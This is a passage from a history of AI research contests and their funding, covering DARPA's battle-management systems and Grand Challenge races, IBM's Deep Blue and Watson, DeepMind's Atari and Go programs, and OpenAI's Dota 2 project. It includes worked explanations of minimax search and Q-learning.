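The idea survived the project, and the Army later paid for a Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate. Its developers intended to demonstrate it in flight in a helicopter, according to Miller's *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*. In late 2025, AI aboard an experimental X-62A jet detected and evaded a simulated missile, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026).

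### Battle management

Battle management attracted less publicity but delivered more. The Navy let developers set up a test room near its Pacific Fleet's operational headquarters at Pearl Harbor. The room received the same data as the headquarters but could not affect real operations. Experienced officers tried each version and told the developers what to change.

The first expert system there tracked the readiness of ships and helped staff decide which ones to send where. Its developers installed a prototype in June 1986. By 1987 the Navy was using it routinely, and it did in 90 minutes what had taken the staff about 15 hours. Another system went to sea on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*. It could not keep up with events, but the Navy found it useful enough to ask for improvements.

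Carnegie Mellon's researchers had no security clearances, so they developed the carrier's system with made-up data and had to guess what kind of information the officers would use. They sent the system to the Navy, which removed all the secret information before returning it for more work.

The system succeeded partly because allocating ships from a database is easier for a rule-based program than recognising a road. But its developers also had to satisfy its users at Pearl Harbor, who had little reason to keep using a program that worked only during demonstrations.

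DARPA's later logistics program, DART, became the best-known result of this line of work. According to Roland and Shiman, people said its use in the 1991 Gulf War justified everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. The online review *ARPA and SCI* cites a bolder claim, that DART repaid 30 years of DARPA's AI spending in a few months. It adds that such a payoff may reflect the inefficiency of military logistics as much as the merits of AI.

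### The races of 2004, 2005 and 2007

In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. DARPA responded partly with the Grand Challenge, an open competition with a prize for the team whose car drove itself across the Mojave Desert fastest within a time limit. Teams chose their own methods and found their own sponsors. DARPA gave them the route, as a list of GPS points, only two hours before the start, so they could not tune their cars to the course in advance as Martin Marietta had tuned its vehicle to the test road.

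The first race, on 13 March 2004, offered a $1 million prize over a 142-mile route. *DARPA Grand Challenge*, an article about the event, describes rocks, steep slopes, dry lake beds, mud and sand, and reports that one vehicle was out after its brakes locked up. None of the 15 finalists finished. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went farthest, just over seven miles.

The second race, on 8 October 2005, was 132 miles long and had a $2 million prize. Five of the 23 finalists completed the route. Stanford University's Stanley, a modified Volkswagen, won in 6 hours 54 minutes, averaging about 19 miles per hour.

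DARPA moved to city driving for the Urban Challenge of November 2007. Cars had to cover about 60 miles on the streets of a closed air base in California, obeying traffic rules among other robot cars and human drivers. Six of 11 finalists finished. Carnegie Mellon won the first prize of $2 million, Stanford the second of $1 million, and Virginia Tech the third of $500,000. This time DARPA also gave 11 teams up to $1 million each to develop their cars.

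### What Stanley learned

Stanley used data to solve the problem that had troubled the land vehicle near Denver, that the colour of a road changes with the light and the ground. Its lasers could measure the shape of the ground reliably only up to about 22 metres ahead, too short a distance for fast driving. A camera could see much farther but had no direct way of telling road from rock. Stanley combined them:

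1. The lasers found a patch of smooth ground just ahead.
2. The software located the same patch in the camera image and took its colours as examples of road.
3. It searched the rest of the image for similar colours, and so marked road well beyond the lasers' reach.
4. It kept repeating this as the car moved, adding new examples and letting old ones fade.

In reddish evening light, the nearby road would look redder too, so the examples changed with the view and no engineer had to adjust a rule. The car used this longer view to decide how fast it could safely go, and relied on the lasers to steer around obstacles.

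The team also used human driving as training data. When someone drove the car through the desert, the software treated the ground under the wheels as safe and strips to either side as obstacles. It then adjusted the laser settings to reduce false alarms. Stanley also learned from a human driver how much to slow down on rough ground.

The victory is weaker evidence for learning than it seems. Carnegie Mellon relied more on people, who spent the two hours before the start refining the route with detailed maps, yet its car Sandstorm finished only 11 minutes behind. Its other car, Highlander, led until it developed engine trouble. If Highlander's engine had worked properly, the race might have become the standard example of the value of careful human planning.

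### From the desert to Google

The military wanted supply trucks and scouts, but the next large sums came from Google, which started its self-driving car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team. A University of Houston-Clear Lake (2022) reading list on Stanley also credits him with helping to build the car. Thrun brought in Mike Montemerlo, who had written much of Stanley's software, and Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team in 2007. The project became the company Waymo in 2016.

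*ARPA and SCI* argues that Waymo would not exist without the Grand Challenge. This is an opinion about a counterfactual, but it is plausible because engineers moved from the races to Google. Google could see from the public races which engineers could make a whole car work, and those engineers had gained several years' practice by competing. DARPA had paid $5.5 million in prizes, plus development grants and the cost of running the events, but it did not pay for Google's project.

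The races also built on Strategic Computing. Red Whittaker, who led Carnegie Mellon's desert team, had run the laboratory that built the Navlab. Some of the expertise behind the successes of 2005 and 2007 therefore came from the university work that DARPA had supported alongside Martin Marietta's vehicle.

### What each format rewarded

Martin Marietta had to pass each test on a set date and could practise on the same road for months. It was safest to use familiar methods, tune them to that road and avoid any improvement that might break something. A public failure would have embarrassed both the company and DARPA. In the desert race, most teams could fail without much harm to the agency, because it needed only one good car. When nobody won in 2004, DARPA could report that and hold another race. Teams also had to prepare for ground they had not seen, which favoured reliability and adaptable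 methods.

But the race also left some abilities untested. A car that followed a list of GPS points did not need to work out where to go, and in the desert races it met no ordinary traffic. In 2004 DARPA described a separate programme, PerceptOR, that measured how well vehicles navigated in harder terrain. The vehicles did well in open country, woods and tall grass but often got into trouble in thickets and among fallen logs. Researchers learned much more about where the methods failed from those tests than they could from a finishing time, although the tests produced no winner for newspapers to report.

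Better equipment explains a large part of the difference between 1987 and 2005. The National Research Council puts computing power at the end of the land vehicle project at about 100 million instructions per second, a hundredth of the planners' lowest estimate of what vision would need. Stanley carried six Pentium processors, which together came close to that estimate. It also had accurate satellite positioning, while the earlier vehicle relied mainly on measuring its own movements. *ARPA and SCI* argues that immature methods and inadequate computers explain Strategic Computing's failures better than any manager's decisions. That is probably right about the vehicle's modest speed. It is less convincing about the decisions to keep the flat-ground method and to leave university researchers waiting for time on the vehicle, because both followed from the schedule.

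The range of the laser sensors had improved little. The 1980s vehicle's scanner had a range of 20 metres, close to the useful range of Stanley's lasers, though it produced only two images per second and Stanley's lasers scanned far more often.

The best result in the desert race rose from seven miles in March 2004 to the full 132-mile course in October 2005, and all but one of the 2005 finalists got farther than the 2004 leader. Computers and sensors did not improve nearly enough in those 19 months to explain the change. The 2005 route was different and may have been easier in places, but the teams had also spent another year and a half testing their cars, and they knew from the first race how those cars broke down.

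## IBM's public contests: Deep Blue and Watson

Unlike DARPA, which paid other people to compete in its desert races, IBM paid its own researchers to compete in public, first at chess against the world champion and then on a television quiz show. IBM's executives funded the work, and they wanted publicity as well as research.

### Why chess became the test

In 1950 Claude Shannon, who later signed the Dartmouth proposal, published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. He thought chess was a suitable problem because it had exact rules and a definite goal, and was neither too easy nor too hard. People also believed that chess required thought, so a machine that played it well would force them either to accept that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by thinking.

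Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, argues that AI researchers chose chess over other games with exact rules, such as checkers and Go, largely because of the culture around it. Players had a standard notation, so programmers could test their work on a huge stock of recorded games. Official ratings gave programmers a number to improve, and tournaments let them show the improvement in public, which was especially valuable when funding for AI fell in the 1970s.

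AI researchers also used chess to answer critics. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the day, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. The researchers arranged for him to play MIT's MacHack program, and he lost. Dreyfus had never claimed to be a strong player, so the game had no bearing on his wider criticism of AI, but the researchers publicised it anyway.

### How minimax search works

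No computer can work through every possible chess game, because about 38 legal moves in each position and 84 turns in a typical game produce more than 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. Shannon described two ways to reduce the work. A "Type A" program looks at nearly every move but only a few turns ahead. A "Type B" program follows only the promising moves, as a strong human player does. Shannon preferred Type B, but the method he explained in detail, minimax, was Type A.

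The program scores the positions where it stops looking, mainly by counting pieces: 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Positive totals favour White and negative totals favour Black. Suppose White has two moves and Black has two replies to each:

| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
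| A | +9 | −3 | −3 |
| B | +1 | +2 | +1 |

Black will choose the reply with the lower score, so A is worth −3 and B is worth +1. White therefore plays B, even though A would win a queen if Black blundered. In a deeper search, the program works back from the last positions, taking the minimum wherever Black moves and the maximum wherever White moves.

Alpha-beta pruning saves work without changing the result. If the program has already scored B at +1 and then finds the reply worth −3 to A, it can skip A's other reply, because A is already worse than B. The program can still miss what happens just after the last move it examines. If it stops after White's queen takes a pawn, it counts a gain of one point, even though Black takes the queen on the next turn.

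In minimax, only scoring the positions requires any knowledge of chess, so a faster computer plays better without anyone having a new idea about the game. Each extra turn of lookahead multiplies the number of positions, so Ensmenger overstates the improvement by calling it linear. Still, programmers who used minimax could count on visible progress with every new generation of hardware.

### Racing fruit flies

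In the early 1970s a minimax program called Chess 4.0 won the main American computer chess championship, and programmers almost completely abandoned Type B. Ensmenger argues that AI lost a great deal as a result. In 1958 Newell and Simon had valued chess as a way to simulate human thought. Later studies suggested that human players seldom look more than a move or two ahead and rely on recognising patterns. Minimax programs did neither, so their victories explained little about how people think. From 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a world champion, which gave programmers another reason to care only about winning.

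John McCarthy had a similar complaint. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is simple and breeds quickly. In *AI as Sport*, a review written just after Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy (1997) imagined geneticists who had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies for racing. He wrote that they would have learned some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

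McCarthy listed methods that tournament programmers had dropped or neglected. Early programs ignored unpromising moves, and a Soviet one rejected moves that resembled failures in similar positions. People also divide the board into regions and think about each separately. He argued that people would play almost as well on a board 8 squares by 32, but existing programs would have too many moves to search deeply. He wanted tournaments with severe limits on computing, so that programmers would need better ideas to win.

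The evidence is strong that tournaments redirected computer chess. As McCarthy admits, early programs sometimes discarded good moves, so examining every move won more games, and programmers adopted that method. Ensmenger's broader claim that deep search came to dominate AI is less convincing, because speech recognition, medical expert systems and robotics all progressed in the 1970s with quite different methods. Some researchers also kept using chess to study reasoning, including Donald Michie, who thought such work deserved intense encouragement (Chess Programming Wiki, *Artificial Intelligence*).

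Government funders do not seem to have pushed chess in this direction. In the 1970s McCarthy told a DARPA manager that a student's chess program contributed to recognising complex patterns in general. The manager accepted the argument but asked that the student not acknowledge DARPA's support. McCarthy suspected that in big companies chess was easier to justify as publicity than as research.

### Deep Blue

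IBM's chess machine, Deep Blue, was an extreme version of the fast approach. Hsu (1999), in *IBM’s Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalls that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if he made an existing type of chess machine about a thousand times faster. His earlier machine, Deep Thought, beat a grandmaster in a 1988 tournament. Deep Blue lost a match to world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996, and IBM arranged a rematch for May 1997.

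For the rematch, Deep Blue had 30 processors, each with 16 custom chess chips, and examined about 200 million positions per second. It won 3.5 to 2.5, and Kasparov resigned the sixth game after only 19 moves. The winner's prize was $700,000.

*Newsweek* had put the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". Hsu, who designed the machine, reportedly estimated that the publicity was worth $2 billion to IBM, but he was not a neutral judge, and nobody seems to have published a calculation. IBM's executives soon wanted another contest, which is better evidence that the company valued the attention.

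IBM dismantled Deep Blue immediately after the match. Six games against one opponent were too few to give it an official rating. Ensmenger adds that IBM never explained the machine's workings to researchers' satisfaction, although Hsu's article did describe the chips. They showed how much special hardware could do for one problem, but cheaper machines soon caught up. Kasparov later wrote in *Science* that a smartphone app could be stronger than Deep Blue.

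The match did little to redirect research, since minimax search had dominated computer chess for more than two decades. It mostly removed the reason to keep trying to beat the champion. Some researchers turned to Go, which has too many moves for minimax search. The neural-network program AlphaGo later mastered the game.

### The search for "The Next Deep Blue"

In 2004 the IBM research manager Charles Lickel was eating in a restaurant when most of the other diners left their tables to watch Ken Jennings on *Jeopardy!*, according to Time's *10 Questions for IBM's Watson*. Jennings was in the middle of a run of 74 wins. Lickel suggested that IBM build a computer to play the game, in which three contestants hear clues on almost any subject and race to press a buzzer. They win the clue's value if they answer correctly and lose it if they don't.

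David Ferrucci, who eventually led the project, said in an interview, AI Podcast's *David Ferrucci*, that executives wanted a public challenge to bring attention to IBM Research. By his account, senior specialists told them in 2004 and 2005 that the *Jeopardy!* idea was crazy, but when it came up again at the end of 2006, he said yes. But IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* credits Ferrucci with pitching the idea to his bosses. His version is more believable because he credits other people with the idea and his account fits the restaurant story.

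The executives committed the money before seeing a working system. Ferrucci had done a feasibility study, but he told an audience that he "kind of just guessed" when he promised a result in three to five years (IBM Research, *Dave Ferrucci at Computer History Museum*, 2011). *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, 2010), his slide deck, lists three aims: scientific advances, relevance to IBM's customers, and capturing the public's imagination with "The Next Deep Blue".

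The contest changed what some researchers did. Ferrucci (2013) recalls that many of IBM's scientists preferred small projects that led to papers. He persuaded about a dozen to join him, put them in one room and had them build a single system. A few could not adjust and left.

The contest also affected the choice of methods. According to Baker's *The programmer's dilemma*, the show's producer would not approve a match unless he saw a viable machine by 2009, so the team had to rely on existing technology. Ferrucci decided at the outset that Watson would not try to understand language fully. When a colleague said they would need the equivalent of Maxwell's equations for question answering, he replied that they had no chance if they needed such a breakthrough.

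The clues were too varied for a large hand-built database. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in an article also called *Building Watson*, found about 2,500 different types of answer in 20,000 old clues, and the 200 most common types covered less than half of the clues. Watson could look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2% of clues. The team therefore combined more than 100 techniques, some rule-based and some statistical, and used machine learning to decide how much weight to give each one.

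### How Watson answered a clue

Watson had no internet connection during play. It searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles, books and other texts. One clue was "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and the answer is Nixon. Watson processed clues like this in five stages:

1. It analysed the grammar and looked for the type of answer the clue wanted, in this case a man.
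2. It ran many searches and extracted several hundred candidate answers, including "Nixon" and "Ford". For 85% of clues, the right answer was somewhere among the top 250.
3. A quick check reduced the list to about 100 candidates.
4. It searched again for passages about each candidate, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the evidence.
5. It merged different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", then combined the scores into a ranking and an estimate of how likely the top answer was to be right.

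One retrieved passage was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A scorer that counted matching words rated Ford and Nixon about equally. Another compared the grammatical structure of the clue and the passage, and favoured Nixon because he received the pardon. Other scorers checked dates and places. For a clue about someone who took a job as a tax collector in 1594, Watson ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and chose Cervantes.

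Watson then had to decide whether to buzz. Suppose it is 60% confident on a $1,000 clue. The average gain from answering is 0.6 × $1,000 − 0.4 × $1,000, or $200, so answering is worthwhile if only that clue matters. At 40% confidence, it would lose $200 on average. But Nedeff, a game-show historian, explains that Watson set its confidence threshold according to the clues still on the board and their values. Ferrucci adds that it took more risks when it had little to lose.

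The team measured progress on old clues that the system had not seen. IBM's previous question-answering system got 13% of a sample right. By 2010 Watson chose to answer 70% of the clues and got about 85% of those right. Champions typically won the buzzer on 40–50% of clues and got 85–95% of those right. Early versions of Watson took two hours per clue on one processor, so IBM spread the work over 2,880 processor cores to reduce this to a few seconds.

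### The match in 2011

Watson played Jennings and another champion, Brad Rutter, at IBM's laboratory in January 2011, before an audience of executives and major clients. The programmes aired in February. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600. It also named Toronto in answer to a clue about US cities, though with five question marks to show its low confidence.

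The broadcast was a demonstration at the end of a long series of benchmark tests. Ferrucci and colleagues had written beforehand that a few games could not give statistically meaningful results, because luck and betting affect the winnings. The benchmark tests, which used thousands of old clues, are much better evidence of how well Watson answered. The producers and IBM had agreed to exclude clues with pictures, sound or special instructions. The score also partly measured speed on the buzzer, where even human contestants who knew the answer found Watson hard to beat.

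### Watson in medicine

IBM had named health care as a possible use before the match. Ferrucci's team ran the unmodified quiz system on 188 questions from Doctor's Dilemma, a medical quiz. One asked for the skin rash associated with Lyme disease. This closely resembles a *Jeopardy!* clue because it has one short answer that a textbook is likely to contain.

Ferrucci knew that a doctor's problem is different. His slides describe moving from specific questions to a patient's entire record, and from single answers to a dialogue. In 2013 he promised a system that would suggest diagnoses, ask for missing facts, explain its recommendations and show the documents behind them. Watson already kept a profile of the evidence for each answer. For instance, its developers could explain why it ranked Argentina above Bolivia as the country with the longest border with Chile by pointing to Argentina's high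 scores for location and supporting passages.

The M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston tried to build such an adviser with IBM. The plan, according to IT Pro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017), was to apply Watson to the records of patients with lung cancer and leukaemia, then help doctors choose care and match patients with clinical trials. The center spent $62.1 million before abandoning the project. Auditors found that the center had skirted the university's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). Because that finding concerns purchasing, it is little evidence about the quality of the system's advice.

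A separate product, Watson for Oncology, recommended cancer treatments. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reports that these recommendations came exclusively from training by people, who told the system how to treat patients with particular characteristics. IBM's executives replied that the product was in its infancy, was improving quickly and saved doctors time. The quiz system's main achievement was finding answers in text that nobody had prepared for the purpose. If the report is right, Watson for Oncology did not choose treatments that way, and had more in common with MYCIN, whose builders also had to get the system's knowledge from specialists.

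So the 188-question experiment used the whole quiz system, while the cancer product apparently did not use that system's central method to choose treatments. It is less clear how much of the quiz system went into the M.D. Anderson project. By then, IBM was also using the name "Watson" for a range of products. IBM says in its own history that the quiz technology went on to help many industries, but its examples include Watson software that analyses satellite images, which the 2011 system could not have done.

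IBM formed a Watson Health division in 2015. Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall* puts the cost of acquiring four established health data and imaging companies, Phytel, Explorys, Merge and Truven, at $4 billion. Much of what IBM now sold under the Watson name therefore had no connection with the quiz. Telecare Aware says that Phytel, Explorys and Truven shrank after IBM absorbed them. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business for an undisclosed price to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative.

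### What outside researchers gained

Watson's engineering appears to have been more reusable than Deep Blue's. In 2008 IBM and Carnegie Mellon University adapted Watson to a government-sponsored question-answering benchmark in a few weeks. It answered about 35% of the questions correctly before the changes and over 60% afterwards, while two systems built for that benchmark scored below 50%. In 2010 the adapted version reached 67%. Watson was therefore more general than a quiz player, although the benchmark questions, like quiz questions, had short factual answers.

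IBM also started a project with Carnegie Mellon to help researchers share and reuse question-answering components, and ran Watson on an open-source framework for analysing text. Watson's architecture let people add new methods and measure their effect on the whole system, and Ferrucci and colleagues expected it to be a lasting contribution. But research soon moved to neural networks that learn most of the steps of question answering together, so Watson's design did not set the field's direction.

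IBM's televised win with Watson also drew on outside ideas and government funding. In *The Brains Behind Watson*, Hardesty (2011) traces several of Watson's strategies to Boris Katz of MIT, who began building a question-answering system in the early 1980s. In his slides, Ferrucci credits earlier funding from DARPA and a US intelligence research agency with giving IBM an experienced team and a competitive system to start from.

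## Game-playing agents: Atari, Go and Dota 2

IBM already had many products to sell when it used games to draw attention to itself, but DeepMind and OpenAI turned to games before they had any. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit in California in 2015. Both hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people can.

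A game provides a score, so nobody has to label the right answers by hand. A program can play a simulated game for as long as the computers keep running, whereas Martin Marietta had to drive a real vehicle around a test road. An investor with no technical training can also see who is winning.

In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described another advantage in an email to Elon Musk, then one of its donors. If a program practises against copies of itself, its opponent improves as fast as it does, so a game with simple rules can keep getting harder. OpenAI (2024) published this email and many others while Musk was suing the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission.

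### How deep Q-learning works

DeepMind's first well-known program learned to play games made for the Atari 2600, a home console popular around 1980. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues gave it only the screen image, the score, the possible joystick actions and a signal when the game ended.

The program estimates a quantity called Q(s, a). This is the total future reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less, because each step into the future multiplies them by a discount γ between 0 and 1. After each move, Q-learning compares its old estimate with a better-informed one and moves part of the way towards it:

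new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here *r* is the reward the program has just received, *s′* is the next situation, and "max" picks the best action *a′* available there. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves.

Suppose the program is playing Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Its estimate of the value of moving left is 2. It moves left, the ball breaks a brick, and it receives a reward of 1. On the next screen, its highest estimate for any action is 3. With a discount of 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3, or 3.7, which is 1.7 above the old estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × 1.7, or 2.17. If the game had ended on that move, the target would have been 1, and the estimate would have fallen to 1.9.

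A program could store these values in a table if a game had few situations, but an Atari player almost never sees exactly the same sequence of screens twice. DeepMind therefore used a neural network to estimate the values. Instead of changing one entry in a table, the program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the target and the estimate, which also changes its estimates for similar screens. Training repeats four steps:

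1. The program shrinks the last four frames it has processed to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and the network estimates a value for every possible action.
2. It takes the action with the highest value, or sometimes a random one so that it keeps exploring. The share of random actions falls from 100% to 10% over the first million frames.
3. It stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation in a memory of recent play.
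4. It draws 32 of these records at random, calculates their targets and adjusts the weights.

The program trains on old records drawn at random, a method called experience replay, because successive frames are nearly identical and its own choices determine which frames come next. Otherwise, a program that was mostly moving left would train mostly on the left side of the screen. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that performance got much worse without replay.

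During training, DeepMind counted every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1, so that the same settings would work for games with very different scoring. A large gain therefore counted the same as a small one, even though DeepMind judged the program on the game's real score.

### The Atari results

In the 2013 paper, DeepMind tested its program on seven games without changing the design between them. The program beat earlier learning methods on six and an expert human player on three. The games came from the Arcade Learning Environment, a platform other researchers had introduced for testing reinforcement learning, so the scores were benchmark results, although DeepMind had chosen which seven games to use.

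In February 2015 DeepMind published results for 49 games in *Nature*. The program beat earlier learning methods on 43 of them. On more than half, it exceeded 75% of the level of a professional human tester, on a scale where random play counts as zero:

level = 100 × (program's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

If random play scores 10 points, the tester 110 and the program 85, the level is 75%.

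The Atari program failed at some games. It scored 0% on *Montezuma's Revenge*, according to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2?* Simple exploration rarely earns any points in that game, and a program that never gets a reward has nothing to learn from. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across a set of 57 Atari games to 2020.

Breakout made a much better demonstration. The program learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall and send the ball through it to knock out bricks from behind. Nobody had programmed that strategy, and a viewer could appreciate it without knowing what Q meant. But someone who watched only Breakout would not have learned that the same method failed badly at some other games.

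### What Google knew before it bought DeepMind

Peter Thiel, DeepMind's most important early investor, invested before the Atari results. He contributed £1.4 million of an early £2 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a long history of the two companies' relationship. He already believed in the company's aim, having said in a 2009 talk that he was afraid the Singularity, a predicted runaway advance in technology, would take too long to arrive.

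The Atari paper came out in December 2013, and Google confirmed on 26 January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind, for about $600 million. Robohub's *Artificial General Intelligence that plays Atari video games* (2014) remarked that the paper was almost all that outsiders knew about the company. The timing suggests that the Atari work helped the sale, though Google was probably interested before the paper appeared, since companies seldom negotiate a purchase of that size in under two months.

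*Book review*, which discusses Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), suggests another possible reason for Google's purchase of the company. Musk had invested in DeepMind and bragged about it to Larry Page, Google's chief executive. Musk tried to buy DeepMind too. Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to consider AI more important than virtual reality or 3D printing.

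These accounts establish that Google's leaders had heard about DeepMind from an investor and could read its paper. They are weaker evidence that a particular demonstration persuaded Page. His enthusiasm for the games is easier to document after the sale, when he showed a TED audience a video of the Atari program in March 2014. Google was also buying a team. After AlexNet won the 2012 image contest, companies competed for the few people who could train large neural networks, and the Atari program was good evidence that DeepMind had some of them.

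### AlphaGo

DeepMind no longer needed outside investors when it took on Go. The game has too many moves for Deep Blue's kind of search, so DeepMind's program, AlphaGo, used neural networks to narrow the search. One network suggested promising moves. It first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. Another network estimated who was likely to win from a given position. AlphaGo was therefore close to the selective "Type B" program that Shannon had preferred in 1950, except that it learned through training the judgement that chess programmers had struggled to write by hand.

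In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in Seoul. Its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi entirely by playing against itself.

How much the match improved DeepMind's position inside Google is unclear. Sutskever, who had worked at Google, estimated in July 2017 that DeepMind allowed 50 graphics processors per researcher and had rented 5,000 for AlphaGo from Google Brain, the company's other main AI group. OpenAI had 600 in total. The DeepMind figures are a competitor's estimates, from a memo arguing for more hardware. If they are roughly right, Google was supporting the Go project generously before it won anything. Sutskever also wrote that Brain's experiments apparently still used up DeepMind's quotas, so winning had not given DeepMind first claim on Google's computers.

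*Book review* similarly says that Google's founders understood the future of AI better than Sundar Pichai, who succeeded Page as Google's chief executive in 2015, but were not active enough to offset his focus on the nearer term. Google did put Hassabis in charge when it merged the two groups in 2023. AlphaGo had helped make his reputation, but OpenAI's chatbot was a more urgent reason for the merger than AlphaGo's match seven years earlier.

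AlphaGo's effect on OpenAI is better documented. When OpenAI won its own contest at Dota 2 in 2017, Musk immediately said publicly that the game was "vastly more complex" than chess or Go, GeekWire reported. The following January, Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, wrote to Musk that there had been two major demonstrations of working systems in five years, AlphaZero and OpenAI's.

### Why OpenAI chose Dota 2

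OpenAI's agents competed at Dota 2, an online game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Unlike Go players, Dota 2 players see only part of the map and have to react continuously.

Brockman testified in 2026 that focusing on the game had been his idea. According to Lopatto and Lawler (2026), who reported from the trial, he also described a comparable DeepMind project, built around another game, that had not produced anything by then. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* quotes emails in which Microsoft executives speculated about OpenAI's motives. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, thought that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wanted to beat human champions and was "perhaps motivated by DeepMind". Eric Horvitz, another senior researcher, felt that the project was meant to show how AI could crush humans, because Musk wanted people to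 worry about its power. Both men were guessing about another organisation, but rivalry with DeepMind fits Brockman's testimony.

### The match of August 2017

OpenAI began with a simpler, one-on-one version of Dota 2. Musk, a donor, helped decide how to show its program to the public. The staff had planned to announce that the program had beaten the best one-on-one player, then let visitors to the game's annual championship play against it at a terminal. On 13 July Musk suggested a match against the best player from the winning team instead, and Brockman preferred that.

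The terminal would have been a harder test in one respect. Sutskever had reported the day before that the program had beaten a strong test player but that people could still exploit it "by playing weirdly", which a crowd of visitors would soon have tried. There is no sign in the emails that Musk or Brockman chose the stage to avoid this.

On 11 August the program beat the well-known professional Danil "Dendi" Ishutin in a best-of-three match on the championship's main stage. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) reports that it had also gone unbeaten against many other top professionals that week. Those games are better evidence of its strength than a single match. However, Chalk notes in *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* that players who had watched the program and learned its tactics could beat it fairly easily.

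### What the match did for fundraising

That night Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that it was time for the organisation's next step and called the Dota 2 win "the triggering event". This meant setting up a for-profit company that could raise much more money. Miller (2026), who covered the trial for the news service MLex, reports Brockman's testimony that Musk supported the change, especially after the win.

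But they had wanted this before the match. Musk and Brockman had discussed the legal structure on 13 July, and on 21 July Brockman wrote that OpenAI should become a for-profit from 2018. The victory affected the timing of the negotiations more than their purpose. It also did not bring in money from Musk. The talks collapsed in September because the other founders would not give him the control he wanted, and he stopped his regular donations.

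OpenAI also used Dota to seek computing power from Microsoft, whose cloud service is called Azure. GeekWire, in an article based on more than 200 court documents, and PC Gamer describe a series of requests:

| Date | What OpenAI wanted | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, before the Dota match | Cheap computing for its research | Microsoft agreed to supply about $60 million of Azure services for $10 million |
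| June 2017 | 10,000 servers with the latest graphics processors, for Dota | Musk called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and thought there was a good chance of a yes |
| August 2017, after the match | About $300 million of computing at list prices, for the five-player game | Microsoft declined, expecting to lose about $150 million |
| Later | A gaming partnership with Xbox, plus $35–50 million in credits | Xbox was interested but would not cover the cost |

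Musk's lawyers later claimed that Nadella had agreed to the June 2017 request for more discounted computing. Musk publicly thanked Azure after the match, so Microsoft clearly supplied some of the computing OpenAI used for it. Nadella congratulated OpenAI on the day of the win, and Altman promised that the five-player version would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". But one of Nadella's colleagues reminded him that Microsoft's publicity staff did not want to promote "machines beating humans", and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning interchangeable graphics processors.

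The demonstration succeeded and the funder admired it, but OpenAI did not get the money it asked for. It did improve OpenAI's reputation, and Scott admitted that the laboratory was gaining credibility quickly. Google then supplied the computing for Dota under a contract. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that other people had a "very large appetite" for investing in OpenAI, but he did not attribute this to Dota. PC Gamer reports that Gabe Newell, who runs Valve, the company that makes Dota 2, gave OpenAI more than $20 million. His role at Valve suggests a connection between the money and the Dota project but does not prove one.

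These emails come from two sides in a lawsuit. OpenAI published those that supported its account, and GeekWire used court exhibits that it describes as a partial record selected by Musk's side. But the people involved wrote the emails at the time, so the refusals are hard to explain as later spin. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports the May 2026 verdict.

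### OpenAI Five and the world champions

By 2018, OpenAI's five-player system, OpenAI Five, trained on 256 graphics processors and 128,000 processor cores, and played the equivalent of 180 years of games against itself every day. That year it won two of three exhibition games against a human team and lost the last after viewers of the online broadcast chose a weak lineup of characters for it.

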